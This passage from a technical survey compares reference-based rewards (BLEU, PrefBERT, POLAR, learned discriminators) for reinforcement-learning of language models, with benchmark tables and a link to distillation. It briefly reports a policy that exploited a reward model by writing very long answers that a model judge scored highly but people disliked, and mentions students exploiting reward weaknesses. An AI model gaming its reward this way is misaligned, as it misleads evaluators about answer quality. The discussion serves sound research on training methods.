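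With only the content reward and no style checks, the smaller model still scored 28.3, compared with 23.8 for BLEU. BLEU's main problem on open-ended tasks may therefore be that it counts every word, including phrasing that could change without making the answer worse, rather than that it matches words at all.

BLEU's speed is a minor advantage because most of each training step is spent generating answers. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU scored an answer up to 48 times as fast as the smaller reward model, but in Jiang and colleagues' runs, a training step took 122 seconds with BLEU and 132 with a reward model.

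### Learned scorers that use a reference

A developer can also train a small network to compare an answer with a reference, instead of choosing better words to match. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this at the University of Maryland in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. Their team included the BLEU study's lead author. Their scorer, PrefBERT, has 150 million parameters and was trained on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5 against a reference. They used PrefBERT's scores as rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained as an assistant, and compared them with rewards from ROUGE-L, BERTScore and GRM, a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

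GPT-4 rated answers to the full test set from 1 to 5. Four authors rated answers to 150 prompts on the same scale, without seeing the models' names. The human ratings are reported separately for each of the three sources of test prompts.

| Training | GPT-4, overall | People, ELI5 | People, LongForm | People, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.31 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 3.37 | 3.40 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
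| BERTScore reward | 3.49 | 2.95 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 3.55 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| GRM reward | 3.99 | 2.30 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Cross-entropy | 2.59 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Training with PrefBERT got the highest human ratings on every source, while training with the two standard metrics did about as well as no training. The size of PrefBERT's lead is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. It reports overall human averages of 3.36 for PrefBERT and 3.31 for ROUGE-L, but 3.36 is lower than PrefBERT's average on each of the three sources. An overall average can't be lower than all of its parts, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

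GPT-4 gave top marks to answers from the policy trained on the reward model, but human raters disliked them. That policy wrote 710 words per answer, compared with 194 for the starting model and 258 for PrefBERT's policy, and it was already hitting the length limit by step 60. This disagreement is a reason to be careful with the benchmark averages earlier in this section, which also rely on language models as judges.

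ROUGE-L and BERTScore failed in a different way. Over the whole run, the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 and the BERTScore reward by 0.25. Li and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak, and GRPO may have made this worse by magnifying trivial differences.

The references were much worse than those used with BLEU, which may explain why this result seems to contradict BLEU's success. The ELI5 references are casual answers from Reddit, some of them wrong, and an older OpenAI model wrote the Alpaca references. The starting model was already a trained assistant, so moving closer to such references could easily make it worse. Cross-entropy training, which copies the references most directly, did by far the most damage. The ROUGE-L reward did much less damage, presumably because the policy could only choose among answers it would have written anyway.

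POLAR, a much larger scorer by Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, starts from a more general question, whether two texts come from the same model. For each prompt $x$, one model writes two outputs, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and another model writes $b$. The scorer $r$ learns to rate the matching pair higher by minimising

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big)$$

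where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. This needs no human labels, so the researchers could train on 3.6 trillion tokens of text from 184 models and model checkpoints. In a second stage, people ranked three answers to each prompt, and the scorer learned to rate the second-best as closer to the best than the worst is. During reinforcement learning it then scores how close each answer is to a reference.

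Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR raised its average over 20 benchmarks from 47.36 to 56.33. The best ordinary reward model in the comparison, which was ten times as large, raised it to 49.64. In tests on another model, InternLM3, a scorer of the same size trained only on the human rankings, without a reference, gave 59.73. Adding the reference raised this to 60.76. Adding the first training stage, in which the scorer learns to tell models apart, brought a larger gain, to 63.18.

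*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) also uses a learned comparison instead of word overlap, in this case to train a model to write peer reviews of scientific papers. Su, Guo and colleagues reward reviews that are close in meaning to expert reviews, as judged by a reranker (a network that scores how relevant one text is to another), because they think BLEU misses technical nuance. Neither they nor Dou and colleagues tested BLEU, so only the ROUGE-L, BERTScore and keyword experiments compare an overlap reward directly with a richer one.

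### How far this is distillation

When a language model writes the references, rewarding overlap with them closely resembles distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher. BLEU training with these references exactly fits the setting described in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), where the student writes its own answers and gets feedback based on the teacher's text, without access to the teacher's weights or token probabilities.

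Other methods in this family replace the fixed formula with a learned one. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a discriminator network to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student for answers that resemble the teacher's. Because the discriminator keeps training, it can in principle adapt when the student starts to exploit a weakness in the reward, whereas BLEU stays fixed. But the reward then also depends on which student answers the discriminator trains on. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore keeps old student answers in the training data to make the discriminator more stable.

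In Chang and colleagues' experiments, cross-entropy training on the references matched or beat training with the BLEU reward on all three models, to within a tenth of a point, using the same references and number of steps. This result would be expected if training on BLEU were only distillation.

Other rewards based on references gained more than copying did. Dou and colleagues trained three assistant models on identical prompts and references in both ways:

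| Starting model | Before training | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.49 | 56.44 | 63.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 54.66 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 65.82 | 70.47 |

Some of that advantage must come from the scorer, which draws on human rankings and was itself trained extensively. But reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of the model's own poor answers, which cross-entropy training doesn't use. Jiang and colleagues also found that, on prompts from the training set, their cross-entropy model was closer to the references in wording than the model trained on keywords and style. This advantage disappeared on new prompts, which suggests that the cross-entropy model had partly memorised the training references. They then used the reward-trained model's answers as references for a fresh copy of the 3-billion-parameter starting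 model. Ordinary cross-entropy training on these answers worked better than training on GPT-4o-mini's answers to the same prompts, scoring 29.2 compared with 26.7.

A student model may not even need a better teacher. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 41.9 after training with a BLEU reward and references written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which itself averages 40.1. The student scored higher than its teacher on two benchmarks and slightly lower on the other two, so it had roughly caught up.
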